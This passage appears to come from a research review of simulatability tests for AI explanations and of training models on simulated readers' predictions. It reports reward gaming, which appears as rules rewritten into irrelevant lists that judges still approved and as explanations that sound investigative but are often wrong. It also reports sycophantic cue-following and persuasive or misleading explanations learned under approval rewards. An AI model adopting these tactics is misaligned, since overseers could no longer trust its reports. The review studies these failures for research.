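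Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets, each of which supplied 1,000 pairs of similar cases. In six datasets, the models made yes-or-no judgments about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, and in the seventh they chose what to do in traffic dilemmas. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, served as simulated readers. They saw a tested model's answer to one case in a pair and predicted that model's answer to the other, with and without the model's explanation.

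Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. The normalized gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to about 37% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. Explanations from larger Qwen models helped more than those from smaller ones, but the newest commercial models showed no such trend. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a lower gain than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (28% versus 34%).

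The averages combine topics with very different results. The normalized gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the traffic dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma models made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues then tested whether it matters that an explanation comes from the model itself. They replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. The table shows the normalized gain for the three strongest models in each family.

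| Target model's family | Own explanation (%) | Outside model's explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and none of the differences is plausibly due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. This seems right, but for rewarding an interpretability agent, it matters more that the outside explanations achieved about 90% of the gain, although the models that wrote them knew only the case and the answer. They may have worked because language models weigh such cases in similar ways. An agent could therefore score nearly as well as the target model by giving sensible reasons for the target's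 answer, without running any experiments on it.

### What the simulated readers were getting wrong

The size of the gain also depended on the reader. The false alarm rate in the table is the percentage of unchanged answers that the reader predicted would change. An answer is unchanged if the target model gives the same one to both cases.

| Simulated reader | Accuracy, without → with explanation (%) | False alarms, without → with explanation (%) |
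|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 → 76.9 | 38.8 → 20.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 → 77.8 | 35.4 → 18.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 → 79.5 | 29.9 → 14.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 → 83.2 | 21.0 → 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 → 84.2 | 17.2 → 11.8 |

The readers that predicted better without explanations gained only about 5 points from them, while the others gained 11 or 12. All five readers predicted too often that a difference between the two cases would change the answer, and the explanations partly corrected this.

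Mayne and colleagues count this correction in the explanations' favor. But for every reader, false alarms fell by more than overall accuracy rose, so the explanations must have helped less when the target model changed its answer. If, hypothetically, half of the pairs were of each kind, Qwen3-32B would have gained 18.4 points on the unchanged cases and only 5.4 on the changed ones, which an auditor usually cares more about. People who are less inclined than these readers to expect change would also have less to gain.

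The five readers ranked the 18 target models in a fairly similar order, with agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out any one reader barely changed the combined ranking. A panel of simulated readers therefore protects against the quirks of one model, but not against a bias they all share.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predicted wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for the commercial models. The label is a little too strong because the count includes cases that the readers would also have got wrong without the explanation. Some errors were also unavoidable because a target model can give different answers to the same question by chance. However, a reader who always predicted the target's most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B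 and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the explanations achieved about 35%.

The misleading explanations don't look like attempts to hide prejudice. In the income data, they were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age.

### When the reader does the task itself

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* gives a reason to distrust such scores. It repeats *ConSim*'s experiments with four smaller language models as readers and adds two other kinds of explanation, highlighted words and written rationales. The target models classified texts, for example by the emotion they express or by the profession of the person they describe.

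In the strictest control, the simulated reader saw only the task description and class names, with no explanations or examples of the target model's outputs. It still predicted more than 70% of the outputs on several datasets. Half of the outputs were wrong, so even a reader that predicted every correct output would have to match 40% of the target model's errors to reach 70%. Presumably the reader and the target model misread some of the same ambiguous texts.

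On a dataset of movie reviews, the readers in this control gave the correct label more than 90% of the time. They matched the target model only about half the time, with or without explanations. They were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting what the target model would do.

Explanations made little difference overall. For three of the four readers, lists of concepts usually raised accuracy by about one to three points, and rationales did not reliably help. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly did worse with explanations.

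Good and poor concepts could also get the same score. One target model classified short biographies as those of dentists, physicians or surgeons. A sparse autoencoder produced a sensible concept for dentists, with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". An older technique, singular value decomposition, produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counted against someone being a dentist. Simulated readers scored 0.712 on average with either method's concepts.

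The paper's explanation, the "shortcut hypothesis", is that the readers mostly solve the classification task themselves and adjust their answers only slightly when they see an explanation. The results fit this well. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, so that the readers couldn't easily solve the task. Telling the readers to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered scores. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations may simply have contained little useful information.

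The shortcut may also help explain why Mayne and colleagues found larger gains. A few facts aren't enough to tell whether an employee will quit, so the readers in their study were less likely to solve the task. Those readers also predicted the answer to a case very similar to the one explained, whereas *ConSim*'s readers had to apply what they learned to new texts.

### Hiding the names of the classes

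*ConSim* tried to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A reader who recognizes a surgeon's biography still has to work out which label means "surgeon".

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested this remedy with a baseline that uses the name of each class as its only concept. For the refund model, the equivalent would be to call the two outputs "Output 1" and "Output 2" and give the explanation "Output 1 means refuse." This explanation is true and the reader needs it, but it contains no information about which requests the model refuses.

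This baseline did no better than the control when the class names were visible, but it beat every real method when they were hidden. It scored 2.2 points above the sparse autoencoder, the best of those methods, and 13.8 points above the control. This is a form of label leakage: the explanation reveals the code, so the reader can go back to solving the task. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully fix the problem, since "performs operations" reveals the class as clearly as "surgeon" does.

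The paper makes five recommendations:

- Include more of the target model's errors in the test than would occur in ordinary use.
- Include a baseline that only leaks the labels, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several simulated readers, report their results separately, and favor the more capable ones.
- Repeat the test with enough random samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
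- Choose tasks that are new or difficult enough that the readers can't solve them from what they already know.

Most of this advice would also improve a test used as a reward. Preferring more capable readers is questionable if they are meant to stand in for people, because a more capable model may be better at solving the task itself. The more capable reader in Hong and Roth's study also didn't predict more like a person. The paper's own readers had at most 15 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and didn't reason before answering, so larger models might behave differently.

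### Learning about the model or about the text

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) compared several kinds of explanation in the same test. Three small language models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5 mini, the simulated reader, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the original answer. The table shows how much the explanations raised the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, based on 1,204 pairs of questions.

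| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reasons written after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning written before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

These gains are large, but some of them come from information about the passage rather than a better understanding of the target model. According to the prompts in the appendix, GPT-5 mini received the questions, the answer and the explanation, but not the passage, so an explanation that quoted a sentence also gave it part of the passage. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised its accuracy at predicting Llama by about 4.5 points.

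The researchers also showed GPT-5 mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. A person reading the passage would already know much of what the reasoning revealed.

The results for some explanations changed with a second simulated reader. With DeepSeek-R1 as the reader, the most influential sentence raised accuracy for Llama by 3.9 points instead of 16.9, although reasoning still did clearly better. After reading the same sentence, the two readers made exactly the same prediction only 29% of the time, but this is a strict standard because they could write any answer.

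The researchers also used trained models as simulated readers. They trained small "student" models to imitate each target model's answers, with or without its explanations as additional training material. Only reasoning written before the answer helped consistently. For the quoted words and sentences, the students' results mostly didn't match GPT-5 mini's. An explanation can therefore score well with a prompted reader and poorly with a trained one.

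An explanation can also be useful for prediction but weak in other ways. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compared explanations that highlight single words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. The automatic evaluation covered simulatability, faithfulness, complexity and agreement with highlights chosen by people. Pairs of phrases did best on most of these measures. They agreed well with people's choices, but removing them from the input reduced the target model's confidence less than removing the best single words did.

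### How a simulated reader differs from a person

A language model often has more information about the subject of a test than the people it replaces. It may already be able to identify positive movie reviews or symptoms of heart disease, so the explanation adds little. It may also lack information that people have, such as the refund company's unwritten rules. When the target model is also a language model, the simulated reader may do well just by predicting the answer it would give itself, which a member of the public can't do.

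People in Hase and Bansal's forward test had to rely on memory, but the simulated readers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* had all 20 examples in the prompt for every prediction. In the revised version of the test, these readers also made each prediction separately, so they could neither get tired nor improve with practice. Long texts can still cause trouble, though. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' short explanations helped simulated readers more than the models' full reasoning, which was more than five times as long.

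People choose what to pay attention to and may skip an explanation. In a user study that Sun describes, participants decided whether to accept an AI's verdict on a factual claim. They could click to reveal two passages of evidence, and 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim. Participants used the evidence more than any other source, including the AI's explanations. A simulated reader receives only what the experimenter puts in its prompt, so it can't show whether people would read the explanation or look elsewhere.

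Finally, people and language models may be misled by different things. Hong and Roth's human readers became overconfident, while the simulated readers in Mayne and colleagues' experiment raised false alarms. Simulated readers may also favor explanations from related models. The Gemma reader seemed to favor Gemma's explanations, although the OpenAI readers showed no such preference.

### Simulated readers at every step, people on a sample

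Combining human and simulated answers in a single estimate saves little money when the two agree as poorly as they did in Hong and Roth's study. It is more practical to use simulated readers to produce the reward and people to check whether the reward still reflects how well explanations help people predict the model.

Not every disagreement is harmful. For explanation $i$, let $s_i$ be the simulated readers' gain and $h_i$ the gain that people would have. The difference has two parts:

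$$s_i - h_i = b + e_i$$

Here $b$ is the same for every explanation in a group of candidates, and $e_i$ varies between them. If simulated readers always gain 10 points more than people, $b$ is 10 and every $e_i$ is zero. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so $b$ has no effect on training. But suppose simulated readers gain 15 points from a long explanation and 10 from a short one, while people gain 5 from the long one and 10 from the short one. Training then pushes the agent toward the long explanation, which helps people less.

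The human check therefore has to measure whether people also do better with the explanations that simulated readers prefer. In the invented training run with 8 candidates at each of 500 updates, it could work like this:

1. At every update, several simulated readers take the test on the same items for all 8 candidates. Their average gain is the reward.
2. After every 50 updates, the experimenter picks 20 of the last 50 groups at random. From each group, they randomly choose one candidate from the half with the higher rewards and one from the other half.
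3. People take the test with these 40 explanations, giving 35 answers for each. Another group of people gives 1,400 answers without any explanation.
4. The experimenter compares people's average gain with the simulated one, and people's accuracy with high-reward explanations with their accuracy with low-reward ones.

Each check takes 2,800 answers and costs $700. Ten checks cost $7,000, about 2% of the $353,000 it would cost to have people score every explanation. If people are right about 60% to 65% of the time, each check measures their average gain to within about 3.6 points, and the difference between high-reward and low-reward explanations to within about 5 points. The margins would be wider if each person answered many items.

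This is precise enough to detect a serious problem. If the simulated gain rises from 10 to 25 points over several checks while people's gain stays at 10, the agent is learning something that works only on simulated readers. If people do no better with high-reward explanations than with low-reward ones, there is little reason to keep training on that reward.

The checks have to continue throughout training because the agent's explanations change, and a simulated reader that agreed with people about the early explanations may not agree about the later ones. Random selection keeps the sample representative, but it can miss rare problems. If 1 explanation in 100 misleads people badly, a sample of 40 has about a one-in-three chance of containing one. The experimenter should therefore also test some of the highest-scoring explanations on people and analyze those results separately.

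When a check fails, the experimenter can return to an earlier version of the agent and change the simulated readers. One option is to train a reader on people's answers instead of the target model's outputs, so that it also learns the mistakes people make. The experimenter should keep some human answers out of this training, because the new reader could match the people it learned from and still fail to predict how others would do.

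## What happened when models were trained on the score

Researchers have tried training on readers' responses several times since 2018, first with people and later with simulated readers. The early work kept the number of human answers manageable by using training to determine very little.

### People in the training loop

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) looked for prediction models that were accurate and easy for people to simulate, measured by how long people took to work out a model's prediction. They collected a varied set of accurate models, then had people try only some of them. A statistical method estimated the response times for the others from those of similar models and chose which model to test next. They found some evidence that what makes a model easy to simulate differs between datasets, and so that no single stand-in, such as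 the number of features, would have replaced the people. The method chooses a model that is easy to understand, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain one that a company already uses.

Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, used reinforcement learning to choose explanations rather than write them. Participants saw several explanations in a row, and a policy chose each one from a set produced by existing methods, based on what the participant seemed to understand so far. The evidence that the policy did better than random selection was only suggestive. Learning which existing explanation to show next takes far fewer human answers than learning to write one.

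The method in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) could in principle train an agent to write. It trains a machine to present information so that people make better decisions. In one task, the machine turned a loan applicant's details into a computer-generated face. The researchers first collect decisions that people make using the current presentations, and train a network to imitate those decisions. They then adjust the presentations until the network decides better, and collect new decisions from people because the new presentations may change how they behave. Most of the training therefore uses the network, and people only have to supply enough decisions to keep it up to date.

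### The first simulated readers

Hase and colleagues trained explanations against a simulated reader in 2020. They couldn't train directly on their leakage-adjusted score because it counts right and wrong predictions. A tiny change to the model's weights usually leaves that count unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to adjust them. Instead, they used what they describe as a game, in which the target model and the simulated reader both succeed when the reader predicts the target's output from its explanation. The easiest way to succeed is to leak the label in the explanation, so they added a penalty for leakage. The training raised the leakage-adjusted score only in some settings.

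Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, trained explanations to help a student model imitate a target model. The student learned with the explanations, then had to predict the target's outputs on examples without them. The researchers adjusted the explanations to improve these predictions, and students learned more from them than from explanations produced by earlier methods. Their user study measured plausibility, meaning how closely the explanations resembled what people would say, and didn't show that people could predict the target model any better.

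### Getting a model to say what swayed it

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the idea to much larger language models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Hase and Potts treated the reasoning as the explanation. Their main experiments used planted cues, which are hints that push the model toward a particular answer. The training has five steps:

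1. The researchers add a cue to a question with two possible answers, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The same question without the cue serves as the edited version.
2. The model answers both versions and writes out its reasoning.
3. A simulated reader sees the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts what the model answered without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
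4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state how the cue affected the answer. It has ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulated reader to the right prediction.
5. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, for up to six rounds.

The last step minimizes this quantity, where $p$ is the probability that the model produces a given piece of reasoning and the answer after it:

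$$L = -R \log p(\text{faithful}) - 0.4\,R \log\left(1 - p(\text{unfaithful})\right)$$

The weight $R$ adds a no-explanation control to the training. A second simulated reader makes the same prediction from the answer alone. If the reasoning changes whether the prediction is correct, that example gets a weight of 5.

If the refund model were trained this way, it would learn to mention the lawyer when the lawyer was the reason for a refusal, and to leave her out when it would have refused anyway. It could keep refusing customers for mentioning lawyers as long as it gave that as the reason.

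Accuracy is a poor measure here. The training cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to general-knowledge questions only 35% of the time, so a reader who always predicted "no change" would be right about 65% of the time. Hase and Potts used the geometric mean of two rates instead:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

Recall is the share of changed answers that the reader catches. The reader who always predicts "no change" catches none and scores zero.

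Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by about 35 points on the general-knowledge questions (the abstract calls these accuracy points) and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. The reader who saw only the answers did not improve, so the gains came from the reasoning. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with a false alarm rate under 3%. Those rates imply a G-mean gain of about 57 points, which is above the range Hase and Potts give, so the gain is large but its exact size is uncertain.

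In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and ends her question with the opinion that it wasn't. Before training, the model's reasoning noted this opinion but justified giving the same answer by calling the offense minor. After training, the model first argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." From the new reasoning, a reader can tell that the model would have answered differently without the opinion.

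Describing the test to a model helped much less than training it on the score. With Qwen3-235B, an instruction explaining how the simulated reader would use the reasoning raised the G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

### Reinforcement learning without rewriting

An interpretability agent would probably have to learn without the rewriting in step 4. That step works because the researchers planted the cue, so they can tell the copy what to write about. Nobody can do that for a model whose behavior is still unexplained.

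Hase and Potts tested how much the rewriting step matters by training gpt-oss-120b without it. The model wrote eight pieces of reasoning per question and learned only from how well those did with the simulated reader. They chose the simulated reader that suited this version best, but it still took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78%, while the version with rewriting took two hours. On cues the model had not seen in training, it leveled off at around 67%, compared with 81% for the version with rewriting.

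The model's reasoning also grew from an average of 137 words to 187. Hase and Potts suggest that longer reasoning tends to be more faithful, so reinforcement learning rewards length along with faithfulness. The extra words weren't necessary, since the version with rewriting averaged 133 words and did better.

The weight $R$ had another side effect. The reader who sees only the answers is usually wrong when a cue has swayed the model, so good reasoning can earn the higher weight in those cases. Training on them teaches the model to disclose the cue's influence, but it also teaches the model to follow cues, because a model that is easier to sway can earn more. With a weight above 5, cues could start to change more of the model's answers. Hase and Potts chose 5 because it kept the rate of changed answers roughly constant for sufficiently large models.

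### Two points on ordinary edits

Hase and Potts trained separate models on edits without planted cues. A language model wrote a related version of each original question, for example by asking about a different substance or changing "most" to "least". The researchers kept only the questions on which the simulated reader and the target model gave different answers. This filter is a good defense against readers who solve the task themselves instead of predicting the model.

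The abstract reports a 2-point improvement in accuracy, but the explanations contributed less than that. The benefit of seeing the reasoning rose on two of the four datasets, from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and from 1.5 to 3.0 on the other. On the remaining two, the reader who saw only the answers also improved. The model was answering related questions more consistently, which made its answers easier to predict without making its explanations more useful. On the general-knowledge questions, where planted cues had worked well, accuracy fell slightly.

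Some individual explanations did get better. In one case, the model had to decide whether a man with a backpack who is looking at white objects on the ground must be hiking. It answered "no", and one reason it gave was that he might be on a street. The edited question put him on a mountain trail, so the simulated reader expected the answer to change, but the model still answered "no". After training, the model said instead that he could be standing still, which applies to both versions.

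The gains may be small because the model can't foresee the edits. Hase and Potts tested this by moving the cue into the edited version, so the model had to guess which cue would appear and describe in advance how it would respond. If it described its response to a hidden comment but the edited question quoted a professor, the reader learned nothing useful. An interpretability agent will have the same problem if its readers face arbitrary edits. It can't describe how the refund model responds to every possible request, so the reward will be informative only if the agent knows roughly what kind of request its readers will get.

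Training also barely improved the G-mean for cues against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. It rose from 53% to 57%, while the G-mean for cues in favor of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. The model had trained on the same kinds of cues against an answer and fitted the training questions perfectly, but what it learned didn't carry over to new questions.

### Matching a model's rules to its behavior

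The reasoning in these experiments concerns one answer at a time. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, to give general descriptions of its own behavior, which are closer to what an interpretability agent writes.

They began with a task in which the right explanation is a number. The model learned to write out sequences of flips for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For half of the coins, it also learned to state the probability of heads. For the rest it could produce realistic flips but could not state the bias behind them. Pres and colleagues then trained it on 40 of those coins. The model proposed ten values of $p$, the probability of heads, and each was scored against a sequence that the model itself had produced, with $h$ heads and $t$ tails:

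$$\text{reward} = \frac{h \ln p + t \ln(1-p)}{h+t}$$

This is the log score again, so the model scores highest by stating the share of heads it actually produces. The measure of success was $R^2$, which is 1 when every stated bias is right and 0 when the model does no better than always stating the average. On ten coins held out of this training, $R^2$ rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model told the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

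The second task was about which requests the model refuses, and here the explanations were ordinary prose. Each update went like this:

1. The model describes in two or three sentences how it handles a category of requests, such as those that involve stereotypes. It writes eight candidate rules.
2. In a separate conversation, it responds to an actual request from that category without seeing the rules.
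3. Eight judges assess whether the response follows each rule. All eight are copies of the original Llama with different instructions. One favors whatever maximizes well-being, for example, and another rejects that approach.
4. The average of the judges' scores is the consistency reward. A method like GRPO then trains the model on it.

Pres and colleagues call this explanation training. In behavior training, the rule stays fixed and the model learns to follow it. They also tried combining the two.

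At first, the model often fell back on saying that it follows the principle "be safe" in every situation. The judges could accept this because almost any response counts as safe on some reading. This answer would have received little reward if the judges had to predict the response, since "be safe" barely helps with that. Pres and colleagues tried such a reward, but the judges' probabilities varied too little between candidates to train on. They settled for asking judges whether a response *follows* a rule, which they regard as their method's biggest limitation.

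As safeguards, they changed the prompt to ask for concrete criteria, including what the model would not generate and when it would help. They merged overlapping principles into ten distinct categories so that one slogan wouldn't fit them all. They also replaced the single judge with the disagreeing judges, which made it harder to pass on a loose reading. Behavior training also needed a reward for engaging with requests, because a model can be perfectly consistent by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so.

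### From −0.09 to 0.81

To test the rules, Pres and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 400 borderline requests and predict whether Llama would refuse each one, with and without Llama's rule. The normalized gain, which Mayne and colleagues also used, rose from −0.09 before explanation training to 0.81 after it. Gemini was right about 73% of the time without a rule, so these gains correspond to about 71% accuracy with the rules from before training and 95% with the rules from after it. This is by far the largest improvement from training in these experiments.

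The rules are less impressive than the score. Before training, Llama's rule about hateful content was that it would not promote discrimination, but Llama offered to help when a user asked it to go through admissions statements and point out minority applicants who might not fit the university's traditional values. After explanation training, the rule listed suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures. The request involved none of these, so the offer to help no longer contradicted the rule. All eight judges approved, although their instructions were to reject rules irrelevant to the request. After training, the rule about human control of AI was likewise about credit card fraud, suicide and physical harm.

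An auditor could still learn from the new rules that Llama will help with almost anything short of a serious crime, which is important to know. But this message is roughly the same for every category, and one sentence could convey it. Part of the gain may come from correcting Gemini's overestimate of Llama's caution. Giving Gemini one fixed sentence instead, such as "This model refuses only requests for serious crimes", would show how much the individual rules add.

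A second test has a similar weakness. Gemini read each rule and wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the rule was accurate. Llama refused 36% of them before explanation training and 92% after it. But when a rule lists only extreme harms, the requests become extreme too. One asked how to engineer a highly lethal virus, which a safety-trained model would probably refuse whatever its rule said.

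Behavior training had the opposite effect on prediction, with a normalized gain of −0.29. Llama had become more predictable without its rules, which were still vague. The training did make Llama much safer, cutting the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. With the mixture, the normalized gain was 0.66 and the success rate of harmful requests was 3.5%.

The method also depends on the model treating some test requests differently from others. Qwen3-8B complied with almost everything in the training data, so a vague rule and a precise one fit its behavior equally well. Its rules scored well with the judges from the start and barely became more useful for prediction. A prediction test of the refund model would fail in the same way if the model approved every request in it.

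### Predicting an edit and explaining a behavior

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on data from CHIVE, their procedure for finding odd behavior and testing its causes with prompt edits. They used supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, and used the prediction score only for evaluation. Their results are still relevant because they trained models to predict the result of an edit and to write an explanation.

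In the prediction task, the model read one of its own conversations and a description of an edit to the prompt, then predicted, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behavior. Qwen3-8B trained on 36,824 such questions, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. Both improved substantially on new conversations, including ones from an automated red-teaming tool that had supplied none of the training data. After training, they predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had not been trained on the task.

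The models also improved on planted cues, which they had not trained on. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its answer, whether or not it did. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer changed and 9% of those where it didn't. It was less accurate with cues in general-knowledge questions, where its false-alarm rate was still 53%.

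For the second task, the models learned to write a full report on why they had behaved in a certain way. The report gave the causes, the edits that supported each cause, and the hypotheses that had failed. Karvonen and colleagues gave these reports to five simulated readers, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and had them predict the results of edits. The untrained models' explanations didn't help any reader. The trained models' explanations improved the weakest readers' predictions but made the strongest readers' predictions worse.

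Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that make confident, specific claims about what an edit would do, many of which are wrong. A strong reader who could have worked out the answer from the conversation does better without them. Qwen3-8B's explanations of how it responded to planted cues support this. The model said the user's stated opinion had influenced its answer in 84% of cases where it had and 82% of cases where it hadn't. It had learned to write explanations that sound like the findings of an investigation without learning to tell when they were true.

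The researchers caution that the test may understate what the models learned. Strong readers had little room to improve, and an explanation can identify a real cause without being enough to predict the effect of the particular edit in the question. When the researchers looked only at behaviors with a single clear trigger, trained models named the trigger more often than untrained ones. But the same procedure had produced both the training reports and the correct answers, so the researchers treat this result as preliminary.

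A reward based on one weak simulated reader would have favored these explanations. A panel that included strong readers would have revealed the problem, but it isn't obvious which of the panel's readers an auditor resembles.

### What carried over to new tests

| What the model trained on | New test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cues (Hase and Potts) | Cues not used in training | G-mean of 81% with rewriting, 67% without |
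| Planted cues | Questions from three other datasets | G-mean up 28 to 47 points |
| Planted cues | Ordinary edits | No improvement |
| Rules for requests (Pres and colleagues) | Categories not used in training | Judges' consistency scores rose |
| Predicting edits (Karvonen and colleagues) | Conversations from another source | About as good as Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Predicting edits | Planted cues | Clear improvement |
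| Writing explanations | Planted cues | From 59% to 68% correct for the large model, no improvement for the small one |

Training carried over from a wide range of ordinary behaviors to planted cues, but not from planted cues to ordinary edits. It therefore seems sensible to train an agent on varied behaviors that nobody planted and to use planted ones as a test. The comparison isn't exact, because Hase and Potts's models had to write reasoning, while the models that transferred best only had to answer yes or no. When Karvonen and colleagues trained on the same behaviors but asked for written explanations, the results were mixed. Varied data doesn't seem to be enough when the model has to choose what to include in its explanation.

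### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

Hase and Potts, Pres and colleagues, and Karvonen and colleagues mostly trained models to explain themselves. A self-explaining model can raise its score by changing its behavior, as Hase and Potts's models did on two datasets. An interpretability agent explains a separate target model, so it can't change the refund model's decisions to raise its score, and the correct answers stay valid as the agent trains. When Karvonen and colleagues train a model on its own past behavior, the training may alter that behavior and make the correct answers outdated, so they tested a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. The penalty preserved the behavior but did not improve the predictions.

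The agent might be at a disadvantage if models have inside knowledge of their own workings. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples about one of them, the target, then did the same with the other as the target. In both cases the outsider predicted the target's behavior as well as the target did. Earlier studies of planted cues reached different conclusions about whether models have such an advantage, and Mayne and colleagues found a small difference between self-explanations and outside ones. An agent that studies enough of a target's behavior may therefore not lose much by being an outsider.

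None of these runs rewarded a model for investigating. Hase and Potts's models and Llama wrote their explanations without running experiments. In CHIVE, Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.5-397B ran the experiments, and the trained model learned from the results. It is still unknown whether a prediction reward would teach an agent to choose better experiments.

In all three studies from 2026, the readers who scored the explanations were also language models, so nobody knows whether people would have gained anything. A first check with people would often be cheap. If the new rules helped people as much as they helped Gemini, raising their accuracy from 73% to 95%, about 40 independent answers with the rules and 40 without would probably be enough to detect the gain, at a cost of $20 at the earlier price of $0.25 an answer. Detecting a 2-point gain like the one on ordinary edits, such as a rise from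 80% to 82%, would take about 6,000 answers in each group and cost around $3,000.

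## How an explanation could earn the reward without informing anyone

An agent that earns approval can raise its reward by writing more persuasively. The main reason to reward readers' predictions instead is that persuasion alone should then earn nothing. The argument rests on five premises:

1. The experimenter marks readers' predictions against what the target model actually did.
2. The agent does not choose the test items, and cannot guess them when it writes.
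3. A control group takes the same test and lacks only what the explanation says about the target model.
4. The agent cannot change the target model.
5. The readers in the test make roughly the same mistakes as the people who will use the explanations.

If all five hold, an explanation can raise the score only by bringing predictions closer to what the target model does. It can't do that reliably without containing some information about the model.

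A text that persuades without informing will usually lose reward. Suppose it makes readers switch their prediction on a share $c$ of the items, and which items they switch has nothing to do with the model's behavior. With two possible outputs, every switch turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If readers' accuracy without the text is $a_0$, the expected change is:

$$c\,(1 - 2a_0)$$

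In an invented example, readers start out right 60% of the time, and the text makes them switch 20% of their answers. Out of every 100 answers, 12 change from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 4 points. A more persuasive text would lower accuracy further.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that the explanation contains some information about the model. That information might be a single percentage, or a fact that is useful only on this particular test. The premises can also fail, some of them in ways that are easy to miss.

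### What persuasion earns

Language models are persuasive enough to exploit an approval reward. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when these experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The experiments didn't test whether people could predict a model, so they are relevant only to approval rewards. They suggest that an agent rewarded for approval would learn to write long, dense reports.

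Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, found that language models' explanations can make wrong answers look right to people and to other language models acting as judges. This is a problem for any reward based on approval or on whether readers accept or correct an output. In a prediction test, the same text might even help readers predict the model. If the refund model wrongly refuses the kettle customer, a persuasive case for refusing her would lead readers to correctly predict a refusal. The text would fail only on other requests, which is another reason to test readers on items the explanation doesn't cover.

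Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used approval as the training reward in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a reward model to imitate people's judgments, then training a language model to score well with it. Wen and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Thirty-five people then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to resist a bad argument.

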